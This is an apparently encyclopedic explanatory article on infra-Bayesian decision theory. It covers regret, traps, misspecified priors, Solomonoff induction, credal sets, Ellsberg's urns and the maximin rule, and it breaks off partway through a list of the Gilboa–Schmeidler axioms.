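# Infra-Bayesian decision theory: acting well when no hypothesis is true

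## Learning agents, priors and regret: the basic ideas

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and act when no description of the world it can consider is both complete and true. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it in 2020. A standard Bayesian agent holds one probability distribution over the ways the world might be and chooses the course of action with the highest expected reward. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of distributions. It rates each course of action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set for that course of action, then chooses the one with the highest rating.

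The theory belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and collecting rewards. It also draws on imprecise probability, an older field that uses ranges of probabilities when the evidence does not support exact ones. Most of the theory's definitions modify those of ordinary reinforcement learning, and a slot machine is enough to illustrate the ordinary ones.

### An agent at a slot machine

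In a simple learning problem, an agent plays a machine with two arms. One arm pays out a coin on 30% of pulls and the other on 70%, but the agent does not know which is which. In each round, the agent takes an action (pulling the left or right arm) and receives an observation (a coin or no coin). A coin counts as a reward of 1, and no coin as 0. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far.

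An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation after any history of actions and observations. The slot machine is a simple environment because the probabilities depend only on the latest pull. Learning theorists call such an environment a bandit, from "one-armed bandit". The definition also allows an arm that pays only if the player left it alone in the previous round, or a machine that responds to something the player did a thousand rounds ago.

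A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does after each possible history, possibly using a random draw. "Always pull right" is a policy, and so is "pull left until it fails twice in a row, then switch". Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every history. If the left arm is the good one and the agent chooses its first arm at random with equal probability, the chance of starting with "left arm, coin" is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The policy's expected reward is the average reward over all histories, weighted by these probabilities.

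An agent with no fixed end date needs one more device, because almost any policy collects infinite reward if it runs for ever. The usual device is discounting. Choose a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, weight the reward in round *t* by γ to the power *t*, and scale the sum:

total reward = (1 − γ) × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The factor in front turns the total into a weighted average, so an agent that wins a coin in every round scores 1, and one that always pulls the good arm scores 0.7 in expectation. Roughly, the agent cares about the next 1/(1 − γ) rounds, which is 100 rounds when γ is 0.99 and 10,000 when γ is 0.9999.

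### Prior, posterior and regret

The hypothesis class is the set of environments that the agent can consider. For the slot machine, it has two members, "left is good" and "right is good". Gelb (2025) points out in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory rule out a class containing every environment, so any learner has to start with a narrower one.

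The prior is the probability the agent gives each hypothesis before seeing anything, here one half each. The agent learns by Bayes' rule. After each observation, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave the observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the agent pulls left and wins a coin. "Left is good" gave this a probability of 0.7 and "right is good" gave it 0.3, so the new probabilities (the posterior) are 0.7 and 0.3. The left arm's expected payout has risen from 0.5 to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If the next pull on the left fails, both probabilities return to one half. Once the left arm's wins outnumber its failures by five, the agent is nearly 99% sure that left is good.

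We can judge a policy for an agent in this position by its regret, which is the expected reward of the best policy for the true environment minus the expected reward that the agent gets. This is fairer than comparing the policy with perfection, since luck limits even a player who knows the machine. A player who tosses a coin before every pull expects 0.5 where 0.7 was available, and so has a regret of 0.2 however long the game goes on. A player who always pulls left has a regret of 0 if left is good and 0.4 if it is not.

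A player who explores first does better. Let the agent alternate between the arms for a number of rounds equal to the square root of 1/(1 − γ), and from then on stay with the arm that has paid more, tossing a coin if they tie. The regret is practically the same whichever arm is good:

| Discount factor γ | Rounds that matter, 1/(1 − γ) | Rounds of exploration | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | about 0.055 |
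| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 100 | about 0.002 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 0.0002 |

The more patient the agent, the longer it explores and the smaller the share of its life that exploration takes up. This is the idea behind learnability. A hypothesis class is learnable if one family of policies, with a policy for each γ, has regret that goes to zero as γ approaches 1, whichever member of the class is the true environment. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023), which states the definition in terms of losses instead of rewards, shows that every class of bandits is learnable. The same is true of a much broader kind of class, made of worlds with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other.

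The definition of learnability doesn't involve a prior, but a Bayesian agent learns any learnable class, provided that the class is countable and the prior gives every member a nonzero probability. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected reward when hypotheses are weighted by the prior. Such a policy also has the smallest prior-weighted average regret. In a learnable class, the average regret of some family of policies goes to zero, so that of the Bayes-optimal family must go to zero too. Since regret is never negative, the regret under any single hypothesis is at most the average divided by that hypothesis's prior probability, so it also goes to zero. For example, if two hypotheses each have a prior probability of one half and the average regret is 0.002, the regret under either hypothesis is at most 0.004.

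### Traps

Some classes of environments are not learnable. The standard example contains only two environments, and in both the agent starts by pressing one of two buttons. In the first environment, pressing left leads to heaven, a reward of 1 in every round from then on, and pressing right leads to hell, a reward of 0 in every round. In the second environment, the buttons have the opposite effects. Nothing the agent does later changes its rewards.

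If a policy presses left at the start with probability *p*, its regret is 1 − *p* in the first environment and *p* in the second. These add up to 1 at every discount factor, so at least one is always a half or more, and no family of policies can bring both to zero as the agent becomes more patient. At the slot machine, a wrong pull costs 0.4 of a coin in expectation and the agent can pull again. Here, the agent can find out which choice leads to heaven only by making one, and it can't reverse that choice.

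A trap is an action whose bad consequences can never be undone. A Bayesian agent can still choose a button (if it thinks the second environment is 60% likely, it presses right), but learning theory gives no guarantee that the choice will turn out well. Matolcsi calls this a big open question for both classical and infra-Bayesian theory, since the real world is full of traps, above all death. He also treats it as a separate problem that infra-Bayesianism is not meant to address. The theory's guarantees apply only to learnable classes, which seriously limits any claim that they cover agents in the real world.

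### When the truth is missing from the class

The argument that a Bayesian agent learns also assumes that the true environment is in the class. When this holds, learning theorists call the problem realizable and say that the prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true environment a probability above zero. Otherwise the problem is non-realizable and the prior is misspecified.

Suppose the casino owner swaps the two arms every night. Then neither "left is good" nor "right is good" describes the machine. The agent could add a hypothesis about nightly swaps, but the owner might swap the arms on some other schedule or in response to what the agent does. Bayes' rule can't add the missing hypothesis, because it only multiplies and rescales the probabilities already there, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. The agent may still do reasonably well, or it may become confident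 in a false hypothesis and choose badly.

A bigger hypothesis class does not remove the difficulty. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, observes that a learner always needs more computation than any of its hypotheses, so realizability requires a world simpler than the learner. But an agent in the physical world is part of that world and shares it with other agents that may be more complex than it is. Matolcsi adds a logical obstacle: an agent with a perfect model of itself could look up what the model predicts and do the opposite.

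### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

An agent that cannot describe the whole world needs a way to hold beliefs about part of it and leave the rest open. Infra-Bayesianism does this using a distinction, associated with the economist Frank Knight, between risk, where the probabilities are known, and Knightian uncertainty, where the agent assigns no probabilities.

The arm that pays 70% of the time carries risk. For a Bayesian, the question of which arm is the good one also carries risk, because the prior assigns a probability to each answer. Suppose the owner adds a third arm and each morning sets its payout probability anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. A Bayesian player needs a prior over that range, and with an even one will value the arm at 0.5, the same as a fair coin. A player with Knightian uncertainty concludes only that the expected payout lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If the owner ignores the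 player when setting the arm, the Bayesian's estimate may be good enough. If he sets it to 0.3 whenever he expects the player to use it, the arm is worth 0.3 to that player, and the even prior was an unfounded assumption about the owner.

One belief can contain both kinds of uncertainty. Kosoy gives the example of a sensor with three possible readings that, 30% of the time, reports one of the three at random instead of the true state. Each reading then has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the process behind the sensor is doing. The noise is a matter of risk, while the process is left entirely open. Mathematically, the belief is the set of all distributions that meet this constraint (a credal set), with no weights assigned to them.

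### Where the theory came from

Kosoy had worked in software engineering for more than fifteen years and took up AI alignment research around 2016, according to Filan's (2021) interview with her. She started from a puzzle that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had posed about several ideal Bayesian agents in one world. Each agent is more complex than any environment in its own prior, so two agents of equal power cannot fully model each other.

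In *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes Savage*, Kosoy proposed letting agents use incomplete models, which constrain what might happen without giving exact probabilities. Her smallest example is a model of two bits that requires them to differ but gives no probability for either value. An agent might know that much about a rival it could never simulate. For decisions, she proposed the statistician Leonard Savage's rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Although the later theory uses the plain worst-case rule, she rejected it in this post because it gives no guidance at a slot machine, where no policy can guarantee more than the minimum payoff.

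The 2017 paper made incomplete models precise for prediction. An incomplete model can capture the rule that every second bit in a sequence repeats the one before it, even if the other bits follow no pattern the forecaster could compute. Kosoy proved that, for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions, with probability 1, eventually agree with every model on the list that the true source satisfies. The proof sets up a betting market in which each model has gamblers whose bets make money if the model is true. The forecaster chooses its prices so that the gamblers as a group never profit. If the prices kept violating a true model, its gamblers would make unlimited gains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Kosoy was a research associate, stressed in its *New paper* announcement (2018) that such a forecaster can make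 predictions about environments as complex as itself, or more so.

That result covered an observer who only predicts. In August 2020, Appel, who posts as Diffractor, and Kosoy extended it to agents that act, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* and the technical posts that follow it. Appel had meant to write up Kosoy's scattered posts in one short piece, but the details did not work. Kosoy then found a more general mathematical object that included the earlier ideas as special cases, and the write-up took five months. By Appel's account, Kosoy contributed almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel fleshed out the proofs and wrote the text.

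The theory is part of Kosoy's larger programme, which she surveys in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). According to Gelb, a broad aim of the programme is to prove mathematical statements about how an AI will behave over time in an environment it does not know.

Appel and Kosoy's introduction now opens with a recommendation that newcomers start instead with Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a five-part restatement published between May and December 2025. According to this opening note, the older text has obsolete notation and an order that does not suit learners, though some of its results appear nowhere else. Gelb works mostly with sets of ordinary probability distributions and introduces the more general objects from 2020 only in the last part, for problems in which the environment predicts what the agent will do.

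## Why learning fails when the truth is not among the hypotheses

Advocates of infra-Bayesianism argue that situations like that of the casino owner who swaps the arms every night are normal, so learning theory cannot ignore them. They give three reasons: the world is larger than any agent in it, an agent cannot contain a full model of itself, and no prior covers every environment. All three claims hold for agents that run on real computers. As pure logic, however, the claim about self-models is false, and the other two need qualifying.

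### How often is the truth missing?

The argument from size assumes that a learner needs more computing power than any of its hypotheses. A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objected that an agent can sometimes learn a hypothesis without having enough computing power to use it. Suppose a hidden function labels every network of dots and lines with a number. The agent knows that the number is either the size of the largest group of dots that are all joined to one another, or the size of the largest group in which no two are joined. Nobody knows a fast way to compute either number for large networks. But if the agent submits a network of 50 dots with every pair joined, the label will be 50 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the agent can identify the function with one query.

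The objection is sound, and a reply under the post concedes it but makes a narrower claim instead: no class is likely to be at once practical to specify, feasible to learn and broad enough to contain an exact description of the real universe. This is a judgement of plausibility rather than a theorem, but it is reasonable, since designers who knew enough to include the true universe in the class would have little need for a learning agent.

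The argument about self-models, which relies on an agent defying its own model's prediction, is weaker. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) avoids the paradox by letting predictions be random. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even when the program itself consults the oracle. Suppose a program asks the oracle which output it is more likely to give, then gives the other one. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 half the time. Neither output is more likely, so neither answer from the oracle is wrong.

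With such an oracle, Leike and colleagues built a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the best policies for Bayesian agents whose priors range over that class. Earlier solutions covered only toy cases. One uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect every round. Defecting always gives a player a higher score in the current round, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. If every policy in the class cooperates until some fixed round or until the other player defects, and defects from then on, the best reply to any mixture of them is also in the class. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply may fall outside it.

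*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completed the solution, which the 2016 version had not fully stated or proved for the original problem in game theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar oracle for agents that are part of the universe they predict. So agents of equal power can, in principle, have accurate hypotheses about one another. But no program can compute a reflective oracle. A program can at best produce a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, with no way to tell how close they are. The construction also requires all the agents to use the same oracle. A physical machine has no such oracle, so the argument from size still applies to it.

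The best candidate for a prior that covers everything is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It predicts the next bit of a sequence by combining the predictions of all possible programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), such a predictor is universal in the sense that its probabilities converge to the correct next bits on every computable sequence.

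No computable predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any such predictor, a program can run it at each step and output whichever bit it rates less likely. This produces a computable sequence on which the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above one half. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem only because it is not computable. More computing power does not solve the problem. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that if all the programs gain access to an ordinary, deterministic oracle, the best predictor for the enlarged class is again too complex to compute with that oracle. An agent whose prior covers every computable world therefore could not exist in any of those worlds.

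### What Bayes' rule does with a misspecified prior

When the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 where a misspecified posterior ends up. Under some technical conditions, it concentrates on the hypothesis that is closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution *p* and a hypothesis *q*, the divergence is

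D(p, q) = the sum over outcomes x of p(x) × ln( p(x) / q(x) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution *p* to a hypothesis *q* is the average amount per observation by which the log-probability under *q* falls short of the log-probability under *p*. Because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, small differences in this average compound, and the hypothesis with the smallest shortfall eventually takes all the weight. The agent ends up with the best summary of the data that its hypothesis class allows, but it may still make bad decisions.

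Suppose that each round has one of three outcomes, and the agent has two hypotheses:

| Outcome | True probability | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.495 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| b | 0.495 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| c | 0.01 | 0 | 1/3 |

The agent can take a sure payment of 0.1 or a bet that pays 1 if c occurs and nothing otherwise. It sees whether c occurs whichever it chooses. The bet's true expected value is 0.01, a tenth of the sure payment.

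An agent that starts with equal confidence in M1 and M2 gives c a probability of one sixth and bets on it. After three rounds without a c, M1 is far enough ahead for the agent to switch to the sure payment, and it does well until the first c, which arrives in round 100 on average. M1 gave c a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule eliminates it. That leaves M2, under which the bet is worth a third, so the agent bets on c in every round after that. M2 survives because its divergence from the truth is only 0.36 and M1's is infinite, even though M2's probability for c is off by more than thirty percentage points and M1's was off by one.

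The failure does not depend on M1 giving c a probability of exactly zero, which no sensible model would do. M1 would win in the long run if it gave c even a one-in-a-million chance, but the agent still fails if we replace M1 with a hypothesis M3 that gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01. M3 is exactly right about c, and an agent that believed it would take the sure payment. But its divergence is 0.82 because it gets the split between a and b badly wrong. Each observation multiplies the odds of M2 against M3 by about 1.6 on average, and the agent ends up betting on c again. The divergence counts every error in the probabilities, including errors that don't affect any decision the agent faces.

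If the data are not independent, the posterior may not settle. Gelb considers an agent that treats a sequence of coin flips as independent tosses of one coin with an unknown bias. If the flips alternate between heads and tails, the agent's forecast converges to one half, which misses the pattern but is the best approximation its hypotheses allow. But if the flips come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the forecast keeps swinging. At the end of each run, the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome of that run, just as the flips switch to the other outcome. It corrects this slowly, and by the time it has, the next run, twice as long, is about to begin.

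Statisticians can recover some guarantees by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning roughly that it settles into a stable distribution. On Filan's podcast AXRP, Kosoy says this assumption is too strong for realistic cases, because physical systems settle in this way when they reach thermodynamic equilibrium, and everything interesting happens before then.

### Policies that learn every hypothesis and still fail

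An agent that does well in a broad class of environments can still do poorly outside it. David Matolcsi gives three examples in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*.

In the simplest example, the agent chooses each round between a good action that earns 1 and a bad action that earns 0. It also sees a bit that has no effect on its reward. The agent knows these rewards in advance, and its hypothesis class contains every bandit. One possible policy is to play the bad action as long as the bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and to play the good action forever after the first deviation.

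This policy is foolish, but it has low regret on every bandit. If the bits are fair coin tosses, the pattern continues each round with probability one half, so the agent expects to play the bad action 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 times in total. On any other bandit, the expected number is at most 2.2. As the agent becomes more patient, its average regret goes to zero, so the policy meets the definition of learning the class. But in an environment that really alternates, the agent never earns anything. A little noise doesn't necessarily prevent this, because Matolcsi describes a version of the policy that tolerates occasional breaks in the pattern.

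Adding hypotheses that predict alternation fixes the failure on the alternating sequence, but the same failure can occur on another sequence. The class of worlds with finitely many hidden states contains such a hypothesis, so a policy that learns this class must behave well on the alternating sequence. Suppose instead that the bit depends on whether the round number is square-free, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10 are square-free, while 4, 8 and 9 are not). Every world in the class assigns a vanishingly small probability to a long stretch of this sequence, so a policy can learn the whole class and still play the bad action whenever such a stretch appears.

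For any class of hypotheses, there is some sequence of observations that every hypothesis in the class considers extremely improbable. Such a sequence is dangerous when it has a simple cause that is missing from the class, because nature can then produce it easily. A random string is not a concern, because the real world is very unlikely to produce that particular string.

Matolcsi finds the example somewhat contrived and asks why any agent would have this particular flaw. He suggests looking for an answer in selection theorems, a line of research on which kinds of agent a training process is likely to produce. His doubt is reasonable, since nobody would write such a policy on purpose, and the player from the previous section who explores first and then stays with the better arm would never follow it. We can learn little from the example about how real systems will fail. But Matolcsi offers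 it as a counterexample, and one is enough to show that low regret on every hypothesis in a class does not imply good behaviour outside it.

Bayes-optimality is a stricter standard. It rules out this flaw if, under every hypothesis, the agent's actions have no influence on the observations, and if at least one hypothesis assigns positive probability to every finite sequence of observations. A Bayes-optimal agent then never takes an action that yields less reward than another whatever it observes, because switching to the better action would always raise its expected reward.

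The protection disappears once the class includes worlds that respond to the agent. In Matolcsi's third example, observations also carry rewards, so the worse action could be worth playing if it led to better observations, but actions actually have no effect on observations. The agent experiments, finds no connection, and is about to settle on the better action when it notices that the bits so far spell out a message in Morse code. According to the message, its actions have not mattered yet, but if it plays the worse action until a certain round, a long run of good observations will follow. The agent does this, but the good observations never come. The bits then spell out an apology for the lie and a promise of a larger reward in a later round.

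Whether the agent is fooled again depends on its prior. Suppose that for each round *n* the prior contains a hypothesis that the messages come true at round *n*, and that every other hypothesis assigns Morse code a very low probability. Each broken promise eliminates one hypothesis and leaves the next as the only good explanation of the messages. The agent keeps complying until the promised rewards are too remote to outweigh what it loses by complying. This takes a substantial fraction of its expected lifespan, however patient it is.

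The example does not rely on traps. Every promise concerns a finite number of rounds, which hardly matter to a sufficiently patient agent, so the hypothesis class is learnable. The agent fails because the environment that makes false promises forever is not in the class. The prior is peculiar, though, because it gives far more weight to hypotheses in which messages are true than to hypotheses in which they mean the opposite of what they say. It is hard to see why a prior based on simplicity would do so.

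### Can Solomonoff induction predict the even bits?

A simplicity prior can be tested more cleanly on prediction alone, without actions. In one such test, every even bit of a sequence repeats the odd bit before it, and no program can compute the odd bits. The whole sequence is therefore uncomputable, so the usual guarantees for Solomonoff induction do not apply. A child would still soon learn to predict the even bits. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) asked whether Solomonoff induction would too, a question that had been open for six years.

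The answer depends on whether Solomonoff's formula is normalised. Some programs stop or get stuck after producing a few bits, so the original formula leaves some probability for the sequence ending, and its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. The normalised version rescales them to add up to 1. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised predictor learns the even bits, giving the correct one a probability that approaches 1 whatever the odd bits are. The same holds for any computable rule that predicts some of the bits and is always right when it makes a prediction. The original version can fail on some sequences with repeated bits, where its probability for the correct even bit keeps falling well short of 1 because it gives so much probability to the sequence ending.

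This result is encouraging for Bayesians. Every program in the mixture has to predict the odd bits too, so none can represent the hypothesis "the even bits repeat and the rest is unknown", but the mixture still learns the rule. False Morse-code messages in the odd bits, announcing that the next even bit will be an exception, could not keep misleading the predictor.

The 2011 proof relied on an unpublished result from private correspondence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) could find no public version of it. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, they analysed the problem as a two-player game and worked out how fast the predictor learns. If a program of *k* bits generates the entire sequence, the predictor's errors over all time add up to at most about 0.7 × *k*, plus a constant. If a rule fixes only some of the bits, the errors on those bits can add up to an infinite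 total, although the total grows very slowly. The sum of the squared errors stays finite, which forces the errors to zero, but the bound they prove for this sum grows exponentially with the length of the rule. They do not know whether a much smaller bound is possible in general.

Rules that hold only on average are harder. Suppose that each even bit is 1 with a probability of 70%, independently of everything else. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the probability given by ordinary Solomonoff induction converges to 0.7. Matolcsi conjectures that it does, but the question is still open. Kusum has proved convergence for a version of Solomonoff induction whose programs can consult a reflective oracle. The proof compares this predictor with a corrected copy of itself, which changes only the forecasts that break the rule, moving each to the nearest permitted value. The reflective oracle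 allows the corrected copy to be one of the hypotheses in the mixture, so the copy can outperform the predictor only by a limited amount. The expected sum of squared errors is at most about 0.35 for each bit in the description of the rule, plus a constant.

These results cover only prediction, not action, and they concern idealised predictors that nobody could run. Matolcsi is unsure whether an agent that maximised expected reward with a Solomonoff-style prior would learn to ignore the Morse code, because the chance of a very large future reward might outweigh good short-term predictions. He also complains that the even-bits result should not have been hard to prove. People learn that a hot stove burns without first modelling the rest of the universe. An infra-Bayesian agent can likewise have a hypothesis about the even bits alone.

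### Two partial remedies

Statisticians and learning theorists had tools for misspecified problems long before 2020. One is generalised Bayes, which makes the agent learn more cautiously. Before multiplying by the probability that a hypothesis gave to an observation, the agent raises this probability to a power η (eta) between 0 and 1:

new weight = old weight × (probability of the observation)^η

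With η = 1, this is the ordinary rule. With a smaller η, each observation counts for less. Peter Grünwald's "safe Bayes" method chooses the η that would have given the best predictions on the data so far. He and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that η sometimes needs to be below 1, using regression problems where the model wrongly assumed that every data point was equally noisy. The ordinary posterior spread its weight over needlessly complicated curves, even though the class contained a simple one that predicted well. A smaller η fixed this.

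Safe Bayes helps when the ordinary posterior fails to find the closest hypothesis, but not when the closest hypothesis leads to bad decisions. In the example with the three outcomes, M1's weight still falls to zero at the first c, because its likelihood is zero and zero raised to any positive power is zero. M2's weight still overtakes M3's, only more slowly.

A further variant drops the probabilities and weights each hypothesis by the rewards its recommended actions would have earned. This would help the agent in the example, since the sure payment M3 recommends beats the bet on c. But the agent has to know what each action would have earned, and at a slot machine it sees only the payout of the arm it pulled.

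Algorithms for adversarial bandits avoid this problem. In this setting, which Kosoy (2024) describes in her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, the payouts can depend on the whole history in any way, even a hostile one, as long as the environment fixes each round's payouts before the agent picks an arm. A standard algorithm, Exp3, picks arms at random, favouring those that have done well. It divides each payout by the probability of having picked that arm, so that its estimates are right on average even for arms it rarely picks.

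Regret in this setting means something different:

regret = the total reward of the best single arm, pulled in every round − the total reward the agent got

With *K* arms and *N* rounds, the best algorithms keep total regret to the order of √(*KN*), so the regret per round goes to zero as *N* grows. This guarantee requires no prior and holds for every sequence of payouts. It rules out all three of Matolcsi's failures, because in each one a fixed action would have beaten the agent by a wide margin.

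However, the guarantee is modest in other ways. If the casino owner swaps the arms every night, each arm pays 0.5 on average. An agent that earns 0.5 has no regret, although one that noticed the swaps could earn 0.7.

The comparison also ignores the effect of the agent's choices on later rounds. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation might pay 3 a round, mutual defection 1, and cooperating with a defector 0. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects earns 1 a round after the first. Its regret is zero, because in each of those rounds the opponent was going to defect and cooperating would have earned nothing. If the agent had cooperated from the start, it would have earned 3 a round.

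Finally, adversarial bandits need either few arms or a simple relationship between arms and payouts. Kosoy gives the example of an algorithm that sets the timing of every traffic light in a city each morning. Traffic varies with events around the city and with drivers' habits, which the algorithm's earlier choices may have changed, so the payouts do not come from a fixed distribution. There are infinitely many possible timings, and a small change might have a large effect on traffic, so the result for one timing may reveal little about similar ones. Some facts might still stay the same, such as the total number of trips from a residential district, even if nobody can predict how many will be to the beach and how many to the cinema.

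## Replacing a single probability distribution with a set

A belief about an urn can be a set of distributions, like the belief about the noisy sensor. Suppose the urn holds 100 balls, all red or black, with at least 30 of each colour. The chance of drawing red is then between 0.3 and 0.7, and the set contains one distribution for every number in that range.

### Credal sets and the maximin rule

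A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, where a mixture is the distribution we get by tossing a possibly biased coin to decide which member to draw from. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary. For example, if the probability of an event ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the set includes the distributions that assign it exactly 0.3 and exactly 0.7. A Bayesian's belief is a credal set with a single member, and the set of all distributions represents complete ignorance.

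Write κ (kappa) for the credal set, *b* for the unknown state of the world and r(a, b) for the reward of option *a* in that state. Each distribution ν (nu) in κ gives the option an expected reward, E_ν[r(a, b)]. The smallest of these is the option's lower expectation, and the maximin rule picks the option whose lower expectation is highest:

choose a to maximise: min over ν in κ of E_ν[ r(a, b) ]

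The agent takes the minimum expected value over the distributions in its set, not the minimum over outcomes. If it knows a coin is fair, it values a bet that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails at $50, even though the worst outcome is $0. It assumes the worst only about probabilities that the set leaves unspecified.

Requiring the set to be closed and convex costs a maximin agent nothing. The proof takes two lines, assuming finitely many states:

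1. The expected reward under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected rewards under its components, so it is never below the smallest of them.
2. Expected reward varies continuously with the distribution, so adding boundary points can't push it below the lower bound that already held.

Any set of distributions therefore gives every option the same lower expectation as its closed convex hull, the smallest closed convex set that contains it.

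This can still seem wrong as an account of belief. In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013) describe a die whose maker has favoured either 1 over 2 or 2 over 1, by the same amount. An even mixture of the two possibilities is a fair die, but the agent knows that this die is not fair. They also show how an agent can lose money by picking a distribution from the hull. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, and its tosses are independent. An even mixture of the two extremes gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.13, and heads then tails 0.17. An agent that sets its prices by this mixture will buy a ticket that pays $100 on two heads for $13, and sell a ticket that pays $150 on heads then tails for $25.50. Together, these trades have a negative expected value for every permitted bias except the two extremes, and the expected loss is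 largest, at $10, when the probability of heads is 0.3.

A maximin agent would refuse both trades. It would pay at most $1 for the first ticket, because the lowest probability of two heads is 0.01, and it would ask at least $37.50 for the second. The objection applies to agents that may act on any single member of the set, as under the rule that Kyburg and Pittarelli discuss, but not to agents that use only the lower expectation.

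### Ellsberg's two urns

Kosoy introduces credal sets in her thesis with a puzzle made famous by the economist Daniel Ellsberg. Urn I contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn II contains 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. Someone will draw one ball from each urn, and a subject must value four bets, each paying $100 if a particular colour comes out of a particular urn. People usually value the red and black bets on the same urn equally, but value the bets on urn II less than those on urn I.

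No prior can produce these values. If a Bayesian gives red in urn II a probability of *q*, the bet on red is worth 100*q* and the bet on black is worth 100(1 − *q*), for a total of 100. The two bets on urn I also total 100, so the bets on urn II cannot both be worth less than those on urn I.

A credal set can produce these preferences. Let *q*, the probability of drawing red from urn II, range from 1/2 − *t* to 1/2 + *t*. Buying the bet on red at a price *p* has an expected profit of 100*q* − *p*, which is lowest when *q* = 1/2 − *t*. Declining the bet yields 0, so the agent buys at any price up to 100(1/2 − *t*). The bet on black has an expected profit of 100(1 − *q*) − *p*, which is lowest when *q* = 1/2 + *t*, so the highest acceptable price is the same. With *t* = 0.2, each bet on urn II is worth $30. The bets on urn I are still worth $50, because the agent knows that urn's proportions.

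Each bet on urn II is worth $30 alone, but the two together are worth $100, because someone who holds both is certain to receive that amount. The pair is worth more than the sum of the separate values because the two bets have different worst cases. In general, the lower expectation of a sum is at least the sum of the lower expectations.

### Randomising, and the game against Murphy

Now suppose that the agent receives one free bet on urn II and may choose the colour. With *t* = 0.2, the options are:

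| Choice | Payoff if red | Payoff if black | Guaranteed expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Bet on black | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Let a fair coin pick the colour | 50 on average | 50 on average | 50 |

The coin guarantees 50 because half of 100*q* plus half of 100(1 − *q*) is 50 for every *q*. A Bayesian never gains from randomising, since a random choice between two options is worth an average of the two. A maximin agent can gain because no single urn is the worst case for both options.

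The gain requires that the urn's contents not depend on how the coin lands. Some versions of infra-Bayesianism are designed for agents that other parts of the world can inspect or predict, and these versions therefore use deterministic policies. They treat the random number generator as part of the environment, and the agent's hypotheses specify how far the agent can trust the generator.

The table describes a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent picks an option, possibly at random, and an imagined adversary, called Murphy in the infra-Bayesian literature, picks a distribution from the credal set. By the minimax theorem, the agent can guarantee as much when it commits first as when Murphy does. That amount is 50 here, because the coin guarantees 50 and no option is worth more if the urn has equal numbers of red and black balls.

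The best randomised choice is therefore also a best choice for a Bayesian whose prior is Murphy's best distribution. But this distribution changes with the rewards. If the bet on red paid 200, Murphy would do best with an urn that was one third red. So no single prior reproduces the agent's choices across different decisions. Kosoy also points out that in an ordinary game the opponent is real, while here it only represents the agent's caution about the uncertainty it cannot quantify.

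### Which Bayesian axiom has to go

Bayesian decision theory has a well-known defence: anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under some prior. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave the maximin rule a theorem of the same kind. Their axioms concern preferences between acts, where an act yields some lottery with known odds in each state of the world. Mixing two acts means using a random device with known odds to decide which act's lottery to play. The axioms are:

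- **Order:** the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h*, some mixture of *f* and *h* is better than *g* and another is worse.
- **Monotonicity:** if *f* yields something at least as good as *g* in every state, the agent likes *f* at least as much.
- **Non-degeneracy:** the agent is not indifferent between all acts.
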